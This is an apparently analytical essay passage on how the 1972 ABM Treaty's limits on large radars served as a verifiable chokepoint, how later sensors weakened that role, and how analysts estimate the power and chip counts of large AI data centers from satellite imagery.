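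The Pentagon had no evidence of such a stock. Its spokesman said the Soviets were not known to be mass-producing ABM interceptors or radars beyond what Moscow's defense required. The Bush administration pointed out that the Soviets had the world's only active production line for ABM interceptors. That would have saved them time in a breakout, but it did not show that they had stockpiled interceptors. Because stored interceptors were easy to hide, the lack of evidence did not rule out a stockpile either. Brown had wanted radar limits to make this uncertainty less dangerous.

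Stored interceptors could also have been used to reload launchers. American intelligence observed Soviet crews reload a Galosh launcher and a Gazelle launcher, reportedly in about two hours, but saw no more reloads after 1983. A reload that slow would help only against a later wave of missiles.

### Flat Twin, Pawn Shop and the parts at Gomel

The transportable radars challenged the treaty's approach more directly because they shortened the lead time for radars. American intelligence first observed Flat Twin, a modular radar, in 1971. By some estimates, a crew could set it up on a prepared site in several months. In 1975 the Soviets took one apart at the Sary Shagan test range and moved it to Kamchatka within months, while most earlier ABM radars had taken years to build. Pawn Shop, a smaller companion radar, fit in a van-sized container.

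Article V banned mobile ABM components, but either side could still design a fixed radar that crews could install quickly. American negotiators reportedly considered a component mobile if a crew could move it within a week. They also told the Soviets that requiring "permanent fixed types" would not necessarily rule out a system shipped from a factory to its site. In 1990 the Bush administration called Pawn Shop "road-mobile" but conceded that Flat Twin was not "truly mobile".

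The Soviets never used the Flat Twin or Pawn Shop radar in the Moscow system. American intelligence had seen only three of each, all in test areas, when the Soviets dismantled most of them in 1987. Parts of one Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container then appeared at Gomel, and another container appeared near Moscow. The Soviets said they planned to use the parts in the civilian economy.

Before American inspectors arrived in December 1987, the Reagan administration charged that the Soviets had begun an illegal deployment at Gomel. The inspectors reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviets had said. The administration maintained its charge but conceded that the parts were probably not meant for a missile defense at Gomel. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, compared the Soviet action to taking a radar from an American test range back to the Raytheon factory and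 leaving it there in pieces.

The Soviets destroyed the parts in the winter of 1988–89. By 1990 they had eliminated every known Pawn Shop and all but two Flat Twins, one at each test range. The Soviets might have built others in secret, but a government planning to rely on these radars would have had little reason to give up the ones it had tested.

The 1978 report's estimate of half a year per site helps explain why people disagreed about the whole country. If crews build a total of *n* sites and work on *k* of them at a time, the job takes about

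T = ½ × n/k years

Thirty sites would take three years to build with five under construction at once, or one and a half years with ten. Finishing in Fisher's two years would require building seven or eight at a time. All three schedules would be possible only if factories could deliver radars and interceptors as fast as crews could install them.

### How much warning would there have been?

The United States would have been able to respond in time if the Soviet project took longer than American analysts needed to find it and the government needed to react. The margin is

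W = L − D − R

where L is the lead time, D is the delay before detection, and R is the time needed to decide on a response and carry it out. If W is negative, the Soviets finish first.

The Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken at least nine years to build, and American analysts found it after about three. Suppose the United States had responded by building a missile defense of its own. Safeguard took about six years from Nixon's announcement to initial operation in North Dakota. The margin is then

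W = 9 − 3 − 6 = 0 years

The United States would have finished one site at about the time the Soviets finished one radar. But if the Soviets had built their radar in five years, as the US Army did with the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, the United States would have finished its site four years too late.

The table compares the time left for a response in this case and three others. The last two detection times are assumptions.

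| Soviet project | Lead time | Delay before detection | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inland radar at Krasnoyarsk's pace | 9 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| One inland radar at the American pace | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Seven inland radars at the American pace | 5 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 30 sites with transportable radars, using existing border radars | 2 years | 6 months | 18 months |

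A nationwide network would probably have been easier to find than Krasnoyarsk, because noticing any one of its radars would have made analysts suspicious. Safeguard's full plan had seven long-range radars. If analysts had the same chance of finding each radar in any given year, and needed an average of three years to find a particular one, they would find the first of seven after an average of about five months (3/7 of a year). The table assumes a full year because a radar site is hard to recognize at first. The calculation also rests on a single case, and the Soviets might have started the radars at different times.

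The Soviets could have moved faster by using the border radars the treaty allowed and adding transportable ones. The United States would then have had to rely on seeing launch sites and guidance radars go up, without the extra warning provided by the long time it takes to build large radars. But this defense would have been much weaker than one with powerful radars throughout the interior.

### Could the United States have responded in time?

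Building its own defense was the slowest response available to the United States. It could respond faster by helping its missiles get past the Soviet defense, and it had been developing ways to do so for more than 30 years. It had tested decoys with small rockets that offset air drag so they could keep up with warheads, decoys that broadcast false radar echoes, and warheads that maneuvered during re-entry. Outside the atmosphere, a missile could release dozens of empty foil balloons and hide its warheads inside similar ones, so the radar could not tell which balloons held warheads.

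A small jammer can also overpower the echo a large radar receives from its target. The radar's signal has to travel to the target and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the echo to a sixteenth but the jamming only to a quarter. A defender can design radars that resist jamming, but at considerable cost.

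Lawrence Woodruff, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear forces, testified in 1987 that a few Minuteman missiles with chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting wires) and decoys could penetrate the Moscow system. He added that the United States had newer devices for use against a larger or more advanced defense. Much of the development was already done, so deploying these devices would probably have taken less than six years, although Woodruff gave no schedule for producing them and fitting them to missiles. The United States would have had 18 months to respond to the fast breakout in the table.

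The Bush administration requested $100 million for 1991 for the main research program on such devices, about two percent of what it requested for SDI. This is only weak evidence that officials did not expect a breakout soon. They would probably have asked for more if they had expected one, but they may have thought the existing devices were good enough.

### Why the two sides disagreed

The most alarmed analysts treated the radars as evidence of a plan. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation described battle-management radars as the component of a missile defense with the longest lead time and argued that Krasnoyarsk closed a gap in the coverage. The foundation wanted the United States to leave the treaty unless the Soviets could disprove the charge. According to the National Academies Press, Reagan administration officials argued more cautiously that nobody could reliably predict long-term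 Soviet behavior, so the United States needed its own research as a hedge against a one-sided Soviet deployment.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, argued in 1985 that even a "probable" Soviet territorial defense would require more and better American offensive forces. On this view, a breakout could do damage before anyone knew whether the defense worked. Uncertainty about the Tallinn system had similarly helped drive an American buildup in the 1960s.

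The skeptics asked how well the defense would work. Brown, who had since served as President Carter's defense secretary, said in 1985 that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar in the wrong place and not a great threat. This was consistent with his 1971 letter, which was mainly about ABM radars. In 1984 Gerard Smith, former defense secretary Robert McNamara and two other former officials wrote that a single vulnerable radar mattered little to a large-scale breakout.

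Fisher's best reply was that if the Soviets struck first and destroyed many American missiles, a moderately effective defense might cope with the rest. In that case, 3,000 interceptors would be more useful than a comparison with an arsenal of 11,000 weapons suggests. But the surviving missiles could carry decoys, and the defense could not stop bombers or cruise missiles. Fisher recommended more decoys, bombers and cruise missiles, along with continued work on SDI. The skeptics also trusted decoys, so they agreed with Fisher on much of the response and disagreed mainly about whether the United States needed a missile defense too.

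### What Soviet evidence has shown

The Soviet records that have come out since mostly support the skeptics. Katayev's 1986 note treated Krasnoyarsk as an early-warning radar, and a year later Soviet leaders were willing to trade its equipment for a ten-year commitment to the treaty. A government planning to break out soon would have had little reason to want that commitment, though it might have hoped to hold back SDI in the meantime.

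Some Soviet officials wanted a larger defense. In 1976 spokesmen for the air-defense forces published a book calling for widespread missile defenses, which started a brief debate in the military press. According to Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey proposed a system of space-based interceptors directly to Brezhnev. A commission studied the idea and rejected it after a heated debate. Velikhov said in 1988 that the Soviets had also canceled a program of ground-based beam weapons, leaving only empty structures at Sary Shagan.

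Velikhov had an interest in reassuring Americans, but visitors confirmed part of his account in July 1989. The Soviets showed them the structures, along with a laser site that the Pentagon had believed could attack satellites. The site's main laser produced 20 kilowatts, a hundredth of the power of the largest American weapon laser. American intelligence had correctly identified a major laser facility but overestimated what it could do, perhaps partly because the building used five megawatts of electricity. The Pentagon pointed out that the Soviets had stronger lasers elsewhere.

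The warning radars also took longer to build than the alarming estimates implied. The radar near Baranovichi, begun in 1982, was still unfinished when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, as was the new radar at Skrunda. If Fisher's twelve radars included these two and Krasnoyarsk, fewer than ten of them could have been operating in 1989.

Graham, who had cited Kisun'ko's memoirs on the SA-5, also pointed out in 1998 that the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding a large germ-weapons program. He suggested that it might have deceived the United States about missile defenses too. That history is a good reason not to rely on Soviet promises, but a nationwide missile defense would have been harder to hide than germ weapons, which scientists can develop inside ordinary laboratories. It would have needed dozens of launch sites and realistic tests against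 fast targets, and American satellites could have seen much of this.

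## Did large radars remain the bottleneck as technology changed?

The treaty's radar limits reflected the technology of the late 1960s, when a defense needed large ground radars to find warheads and guide interceptors to them. Over the next few decades, engineers built infrared telescopes that could track warheads, small mobile radars that could share data, and large radars assembled from factory-made modules. Each development weakened part of the case for treating large radars as a bottleneck.

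### What an infrared telescope can do in a radar's place

A warhead coasting through space is at roughly room temperature, so it emits heat radiation that is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers. A cooled telescope on a satellite, a rocket or a high-flying aircraft can detect this radiation against the cold of space without emitting anything itself. The radiation travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance, while a radar echo weakens with the fourth power. Doubling the range therefore requires 16 times the power-aperture product for a radar, but only four times the mirror area for a telescope with the same noise level.

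A telescope also measures direction very precisely. The smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is about

θ = 1.22 λ/D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the mirror's diameter. For a half-meter mirror at 10 micrometers, this is about 24 millionths of a radian, or 49 meters at a distance of 2,000 kilometers. The beam of a Pave Paws radar is about 75 kilometers wide at that distance.

One telescope can't directly measure the distance to the warhead, but two can triangulate it. If the telescopes are b apart and each is about R from the warhead, the error in range is roughly R²θ/b. With b at 1,000 kilometers and R at 2,000 kilometers, the error is about 100 meters, slightly better than the range resolution of the original Pave Paws radars. Errors in pointing the telescopes would make the actual error larger.

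Telescopes have weaknesses too. They see only a small patch of sky at a time, a warm balloon can look much like a warhead, and nuclear explosions can blind them. Even so, the first phase of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have relied almost entirely on infrared sensors to find and track Soviet missiles. *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two planned sets of satellites, one to detect missiles at launch and another in low orbit to track warheads and distinguish them from decoys.

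An infrared sensor on the interceptor also reduces the guidance that the radar must provide. The radar only has to bring the interceptor close enough for the sensor to find the target, whereas Safeguard's radar had to steer each interceptor until its nuclear warhead exploded. As early as 1969, according to CSIS, Army simulations suggested that an interceptor with an optical sensor, helped by ground radars, might hit a warhead directly. Onboard sensors are one reason the United States could later use warning radars such as Thule and Fylingdales in a missile defense, despite their wide beams.

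### Components, adjuncts and Agreed Statement D

The treaty's drafters had expected substitutes for radars. Agreed Statement D, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, covered future systems "based on other physical principles" with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If either side created such a system, the two sides were to discuss limits on it in the Standing Consultative Commission and agree on them by amending the treaty. Neither side could deploy the system in the meantime.

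The negotiators had also agreed that the treaty would not limit an "adjunct", a device that could help an ABM radar but not replace it. The distinction mattered most for sensors on aircraft and satellites, because under the strict reading, Article V banned even testing an airborne or space-based component, but either side could test and deploy an adjunct. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, under which it could test space-based components that used new physical principles. It did not put this reading into practice, so American officials still had to argue that each new sensor was only an adjunct.

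The Airborne Optical Adjunct shows how hard it was to judge whether a new sensor could do a large radar's job. It was a Boeing 767 with a three-ton infrared sensor in a large bulge on its roof. The SDI Organization first said the aircraft would find targets at long range, track them, distinguish warheads from decoys and pass the results to a ground radar. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar in North Dakota did a similar job. After critics questioned whether the project was legal, the organization told Congress in 1988 that the sensor could not perform a radar's basic functions of finding and continuously tracking a target. A year later it reported that the aircraft would test long-range detection and that engineers were adding the missing tracking ability.

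The aircraft may still have been legal, because its sensor could search only a small part of the sky at a time. But the Soviets could not have checked this from outside, because they could see the bulge on the roof but not the detectors and computers that determined what the sensor could do. A telescope also gives off no signal to show whether it is operating during an ABM test.

Statement D had two further gaps. It set no numerical threshold, like the three million for radars, at which a sensor counted as a substitute. It also suggested comparing one new device with one old component, although several devices could share a radar's work. A satellite might detect the missile, an aircraft might track it, and the interceptor might find the warhead on its own. Each device could plausibly count as an adjunct, but together they might replace the radar.

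In 1990, supporters of the treaty suggested ways to close these gaps. Each side would declare its large infrared sensors and keep those on aircraft at least 1,000 kilometers from ABM tests. Satellites with large mirrors would have to orbit below 500 kilometers, where they would be easier to attack, like the warning radars that the treaty required to be on the border. The American government preferred to leave such sensors unlimited. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, thought this was against the country's long-term military interests. His argument is persuasive if the aim was to preserve warning of a breakout, because a country could have tested the sensors in peacetime and then deployed them faster than it could build large radars.

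### Radars that can move

Compact radars weakened the limits in a different way, because they can stand closer to the missile's path. By the search-radar equation, the required power-aperture product is proportional to R⁴Ω/t. A patch of sky with area S at distance R fills a solid angle Ω = S/R², so

P·A ~ S·R²/t

A radar at a quarter of the distance needs only a sixteenth of the power-aperture product to search the same patch equally often. A radar at the treaty limit of 3 million watt-square meters, placed 500 kilometers from the missiles' path, could therefore match one of 48 million watt-square meters placed 2,000 kilometers away.

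The TPY-2 is small enough to be used this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that aircraft can carry it and that it can start operating within four hours of reaching its site. A crew needed several months to set up the Soviet Flat Twin radar. The TPY-2's wavelength of about three centimeters gives it a beam roughly 14 kilometers wide at a distance of 2,000 kilometers, and it can measure range to within 25 centimeters. It took part in two tests of the American national missile defense, from Alaska in 2008 and Wake Island in 2010.

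Ships give the defender more choice about where to place its radars. By April 2016 the Navy had fitted 33 ships with a missile-defense version of its Aegis system, which uses the SPY-1 radar. These ships can launch an interceptor using tracks from another ship or a TPY-2 radar, before their own radar detects the target. A network of ships and transportable radars is also harder to find than Safeguard's two radar buildings were, and it can keep working after losing some of its ships or radars.

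Both radars were well below the treaty's size limit. The treaty banned mobile and sea-based ABM radars, but whether a compact radar counted as one depended on its software, its data links and the missiles it worked with. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors struggled with this question in the 1990s, when the United States was developing the THAAD system to defend against shorter-range missiles. A 1997 agreement would have distinguished such theater defenses from ABM systems mainly by the speeds of their interceptors and test targets, but it never took effect. In September 2004, two years after the treaty ended, the Navy began stationing destroyers in the Pacific to track long-range missiles for the national missile defense system.

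These networks have not made large radars unnecessary. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2011 that the SPY-1 was inadequate for the planned defense of Europe, which would need radars with much longer range. A year later, the co-chairman of a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed and said other radars would have to supply the tracks. A TPY-2 cannot search nearly as much sky as a large warning radar because its power-aperture product is much smaller, only about a quarter of what the treaty allowed. Matching the power-aperture product of one face of the radar at Thule would take about 175 TPY-2s.

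The Navy responded by ordering a more powerful shipboard radar, the SPY-6, for destroyers due to enter service from about 2023. Its antenna is 14 feet wide instead of about 12, and its signal-to-noise ratio against a given target is about 32 times as high. When a radar points at a target for a fixed time, this ratio is proportional to power times the square of antenna area. If the whole improvement came from power and area, the new radar would have a power-aperture product of about 11 million per face. Better receivers probably account for some of the improvement, but they would have to account for a factor of almost four to bring the product below the treaty's limit of three million. The SPY-6 would therefore probably have exceeded the limit, and the ships that carry it can sail anywhere.

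Even this fell short of the signal-to-noise ratio that one Navy study called for, which was nearly 1,000 times that of the SPY-1 against the hardest threats. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, that would require an antenna more than 20 feet across, and the Navy had concluded that its destroyers could carry one no larger than 14 feet.

### How fast does Russia build its new radars?

Russia's Voronezh warning radars are still large and fixed in place, but crews assemble them from container-sized modules. In August 2013, a Defense Ministry spokesman said this had cut construction time from five to nine years for earlier radars to 12 to 18 months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Begins Construction of New Anti-Missile Radar*. *New radar at Lekhtusi*, from the defense news site DefenceTalk, reported that the first Voronezh, near St. Petersburg, took 18 months.

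The record at individual sites is less impressive.

| Site | Start of work | First operation | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekhtusi | Before December 2005 | Trial service, December 2006 | Full service, February 2012 |
| Orsk | August 2013 | December 2016 | Full service, December 2017 |
| Vorkuta | Announced in late 2013 | Expected in 2021 | Operating by 2026 |
| Olenegorsk | By 2019 | Due in 2017, then in 2022 | Listed as under construction in 2026 |

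The Orsk radar is the best check on the official claim, because the spokesman made the claim while announcing the start of work there. Orsk took three years and four months to begin operating, at least twice as long as he said a Voronezh needed. Lekhtusi may have reached trial service in 18 months, but crews began testing it with only a third of the antenna in place, and it took five more years to enter full service. It was the first radar of its type, which probably explains some of that delay.

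The official figure may cover only the time it takes to put up the structure. The Yeniseysk radar was nearly complete in the 2014 images but did not begin initial operations until December 2016. The 2026 status of Olenegorsk comes from *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian forces. That status may be out of date, since a 2021 image already showed a largely finished building.

The new method of building radars is still faster than the old one. The Soviet range of five to nine years seems realistic, since the Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken at least nine. Orsk took about a third less time than the American Perimeter Acquisition Radar and less than half as long as Krasnoyarsk. If the United States had needed three years to notice a radar built as quickly as Orsk, it would have had only four months left to respond. It would probably have noticed sooner, because outside analysts were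 following the Yeniseysk site within about a year of construction starting.

Prefabrication also makes construction harder to monitor, because satellites can see crews assembling the modules but may not see the modules being made in a factory. A country could store finished modules, much as Harold Brown feared the Soviets would store interceptors, and start visible construction only when it was ready to break out. A rival's warning time could then fall well below the three years at Orsk.

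The smaller power supply removes another clue. Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) reports that one Voronezh model uses 0.7 megawatts, compared with 2 megawatts for the older Dnepr and 50 for the Daryal, the type built at Krasnoyarsk. DefenceTalk says the Voronezh uses a seventh as much power as the Daryal, which would put the Daryal at about 5 megawatts. One of the two figures is probably off by a factor of ten, but the drop is large either way.

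### What missile defenses use in 2026

Moscow's missile defense still depends on a large radar. *Early warning* lists 68 short-range interceptors and the battle-management radar that NATO called Pill Box. Russia has removed the system's 32 long-range interceptors but kept the radar and is upgrading its software. Russia has launched six new early-warning satellites, and four of them may be working. They probably provide continuous coverage of possible launch areas, but reliable detection would likely take a full set of ten. Russia therefore still has reason to maintain its radars.

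The American system mixes old and new sensors. It relies on warning radars from the 1980s, which CSIS says the United States has "pressed into service" for tracking, with some limitations. Transportable radars and ships can also track missiles from closer to the launch site, and infrared sensors guide the interceptors at the end of their flight.

The plans for Golden Dome, the larger defense that President Trump ordered in January 2025, put more of this work in space. His executive order called for faster deployment of satellites that track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, another layer of satellites to watch missiles continuously, and interceptors based in orbit. It did not call for a new large ground radar. The order shows that American planners no longer assume a larger defense must begin with large radars, but it does not show that satellites can replace those radars in a heavy attack.

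### Which tests do large radars still pass?

A good chokepoint must be necessary, slow to build, visible, measurable and hard to replace. Large radars met some of these criteria better than others in 1972, and they meet fewer now.

| Test | 1972 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a nationwide defense | Yes | Still important, but other sensors can do much of the work |
| Slow to build | Five to nine years | About three years at Orsk, perhaps less with stored modules |
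| Visible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes for the largest, less so for small ones | The same |
| Hard to replace | Yes, with some doubt about air-defense radars | No, if a country has enough satellites and mobile radars |

Of the features that made large radars useful to limit, visibility has held up best. Commercial satellites now let private analysts follow construction that only governments could once see. The radars also remain as vulnerable to attack as the treaty's drafters wanted. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the Russian early-warning site at Armavir and appear to have damaged both of its radars.

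A limit on radar size would still restrict a country that lacked good tracking satellites and had to build its defense around ground radars. It would restrict the United States much less, because the United States could expand its defense with satellites, ships and interceptors without changing its large radars. To limit that kind of defense, a new treaty would also have to cover sensors in orbit. The size of a sensor's mirror wouldn't reliably show its purpose, because astronomy and satellite tracking need mirrors just as large.

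## Can large AI data centers be seen and measured from outside?

Private analysts use commercial satellite images to follow the construction of Russian radars, and they can follow the growth of large AI data centers in the same way. From these images, they can usually estimate a site's electrical power to within a factor of about 1.4. Their estimates of computing capacity are less reliable because they can't see the chips inside.

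### What is inside a large data center?

A company trains an AI model by feeding it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. Thousands of specialized chips share the work. Similar chips then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Researchers call the processing capacity for training and inference "compute". One unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision.

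Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these sites, counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or a hardware owner. It measures a site mainly by its IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. The whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more, largely for cooling.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled every year since 2019. The leader in March 2025, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, belonged to Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in early November 2026, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. By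 the end of that month, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At most large data centers, the equipment that removes this heat stands beside the building or on the roof, so it is visible from outside, as a radar is because it needs a clear view of the sky. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

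An analyst can estimate the number of chips in four steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units. In an image with 30 centimeters or less per pixel, the analyst can also count the fans on each unit.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI does this from the number and size of the fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Convert the total to IT power. The "cooling overhead" allows for heat from lighting and power supplies:

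   IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

4. Divide by the power needed to run each chip:

   Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The last two factors cover the processors, memory and networking equipment that support the AI chips. For one recent Nvidia system, they multiply the chip's own power by about 1.74.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the second step. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

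### A worked example: Colossus 2

In June 2026 the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI's error analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the likely range is about 610 to 1,190 megawatts.

The next step requires the power per chip. In a filing for its stock offering, SpaceX, which now owns the site, reported that the first cluster there had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and used about 210 megawatts. That is 1.9 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes about 2.2 kilowatts. The estimate is then

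850,000 kW / 2.2 kW ≈ 390,000 chips

with a range of about 280,000 to 540,000. The filing describes at least 440,000 processors in the phases that Epoch AI believes were running by June, so the range includes the company's figure. This is an easy test, however, because the power per chip came from the same filing. An analyst who didn't know the type of chip would have had a much wider range.

The published figure of 946 megawatts also depends on the filing, because it is the 830 megawatts of server power the company described there plus 14 percent. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment and the site's gas turbines, which could supply about 900 megawatts, to check that the company had finished the expansion on time. The three figures are close, but only the cooling and turbine figures come from what an outsider could see.

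### How far can the estimates be trusted?

Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77 and 118 percent of the reference estimates available for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it.

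Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. That was implausible for a building of its size, so the analysts looked for a mistake, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147, of which about 103 was IT power. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 megawatts, or 103 each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that the developer, Crusoe, had already reported the same figure. The match is therefore better evidence that the two companies agreed than that power can be estimated accurately from images.

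Images have been more useful for exposing exaggeration. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* cited Epoch AI's analysis of a satellite image, which found only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found a similar case in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures of its new data center were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were still unfinished.

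Both companies wanted their sites to look bigger or more advanced than they were. The images easily showed otherwise because equipment was missing. An owner who wanted a site to look smaller would hide equipment, and neither case tested whether analysts could detect that.

### How fast do data centers go up?

Data centers take much less time to build than large radars did. In the table, the dates for Colossus 2 and Abilene come from the construction logs already mentioned. The dates for Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and those for Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

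| Installation | Start of work | First operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (converted factory) | April 2024 | August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| Colossus 2 (next to an existing building) | February 2025 | October 2025 | Under 8 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| Orsk radar | August 2013 | December 2016 | 3 years 4 months |
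| Perimeter Acquisition Radar | April 1970 | April 1975 | 5 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | Never | At least 9 years, if finished |

The data center dates are for the first building or cluster of chips, which may be a small part of the final site. Colossus 1 began with about 35 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 29 months to get all eight buildings at Abilene running. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a real estate news article about Epoch AI's data, gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in that data.

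A data center can also start work long before construction ends. Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June 2026. Half a data center is much more useful than a large radar with half its antenna missing, so outsiders watching the construction have less time before a data center becomes useful than they would with a radar.

American analysts took three years to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar. With the same delay, the four data centers in the table would all have been running before analysts noticed them. Analysts now have much better coverage. Low-resolution images show land clearing and new buildings, and are available about every three days, though clouds can hide a site. Someone still has to recognize what the building is for. Unless it has other evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished.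 An analyst who recognized a data center only at that stage would have about five months' warning.

Converting an existing building can leave outsiders even less time to notice a data center before it starts running. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, a company called Phoenix LLC bought a former Electrolux factory in December 2023 without announcing it, and the factory later became Colossus 1. A satellite photograph of the factory from that winter would have shown little change. The public learned of the project in June 2024, about two months before the first chips were running.

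The start of operations is harder to see than construction. At Abilene, Epoch AI looked for neatly parked cars in place of trucks and construction equipment. At Horinger, it looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored marks around the fans. Satellite cameras can record different colors at slightly different moments, so moving fan blades leave these marks. But a fan might be turning during a test, and parked cars show only that people are there.

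### Permits, power lines, heat and chip sales

American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators. The application may list each generator's capacity and include blueprints, so it can reveal a site's planned size before construction begins. But backup power is often well below peak demand at the largest sites, and companies change their plans. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene.

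Grid connections gave a closer estimate than cooling equipment at Colossus 1. In 2024 the Memphis utility labeled a planned 150-megawatt substation there on a satellite image. A later image showed another substation of about the same size, so analysts could guess that it would supply a similar amount. The utility then confirmed that xAI had requested 300 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment had ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

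A company can also generate its own electricity, as xAI did at Colossus 1. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in the spring of 2025 showed 35, so an analyst relying on the permit would have missed more than half of them.

Thermal images may help show whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI sometimes takes them with drones. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat differences at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, fine enough to separate many buildings and perhaps some of their equipment. The Federation of American Scientists suggested using it to look for heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but did not test this. Even a perfect heat measurement would show only the electricity a site was using at that moment, not its full capacity. Average consumption at large data centers is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

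Analysts can also estimate how much computing capacity chip manufacturers have sold and compare it with the capacity at known sites. Using this method, Epoch AI calculated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This suggests that a great deal of compute is at sites outside the database, but sales data don't show where. Much of it may be in ordinary small data centers that nobody has tried to hide.

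### Which chips are inside?

Two data centers that use the same amount of power can have very different computing capacities. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene and Horinger with its estimates in *Google Omaha* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Zhangbei is in northern China.

| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
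| Google Omaha | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

Abilene has more than six times as much compute per megawatt as Zhangbei. An analyst who knew only that a site had 170 megawatts could therefore narrow its capacity only to between about 32,000 and 210,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the range would be about 23,000 to 295,000.

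Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site uses from who bought what, assuming about three months between sale and installation, and these inferences can be wrong. In November 2026 it cut its estimate of the computing capacity at another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. It did so after replacing its assumption that the site used only Huawei's 910C chip with an assumed mixture of four types, including Nvidia's H20. Its estimate of the site's electrical power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

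Owners can also install better chips in an existing building. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of a data center's cost goes into its servers and network, which are inside, where a satellite can't see them. The electronics of a Safeguard radar made up about a quarter of its cost. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance per watt of leading systems had grown by a factor of 1.34 each year. After three years at that rate, the same electrical supply would support about 2.4 times as much compute, perhaps with little visible change outside.

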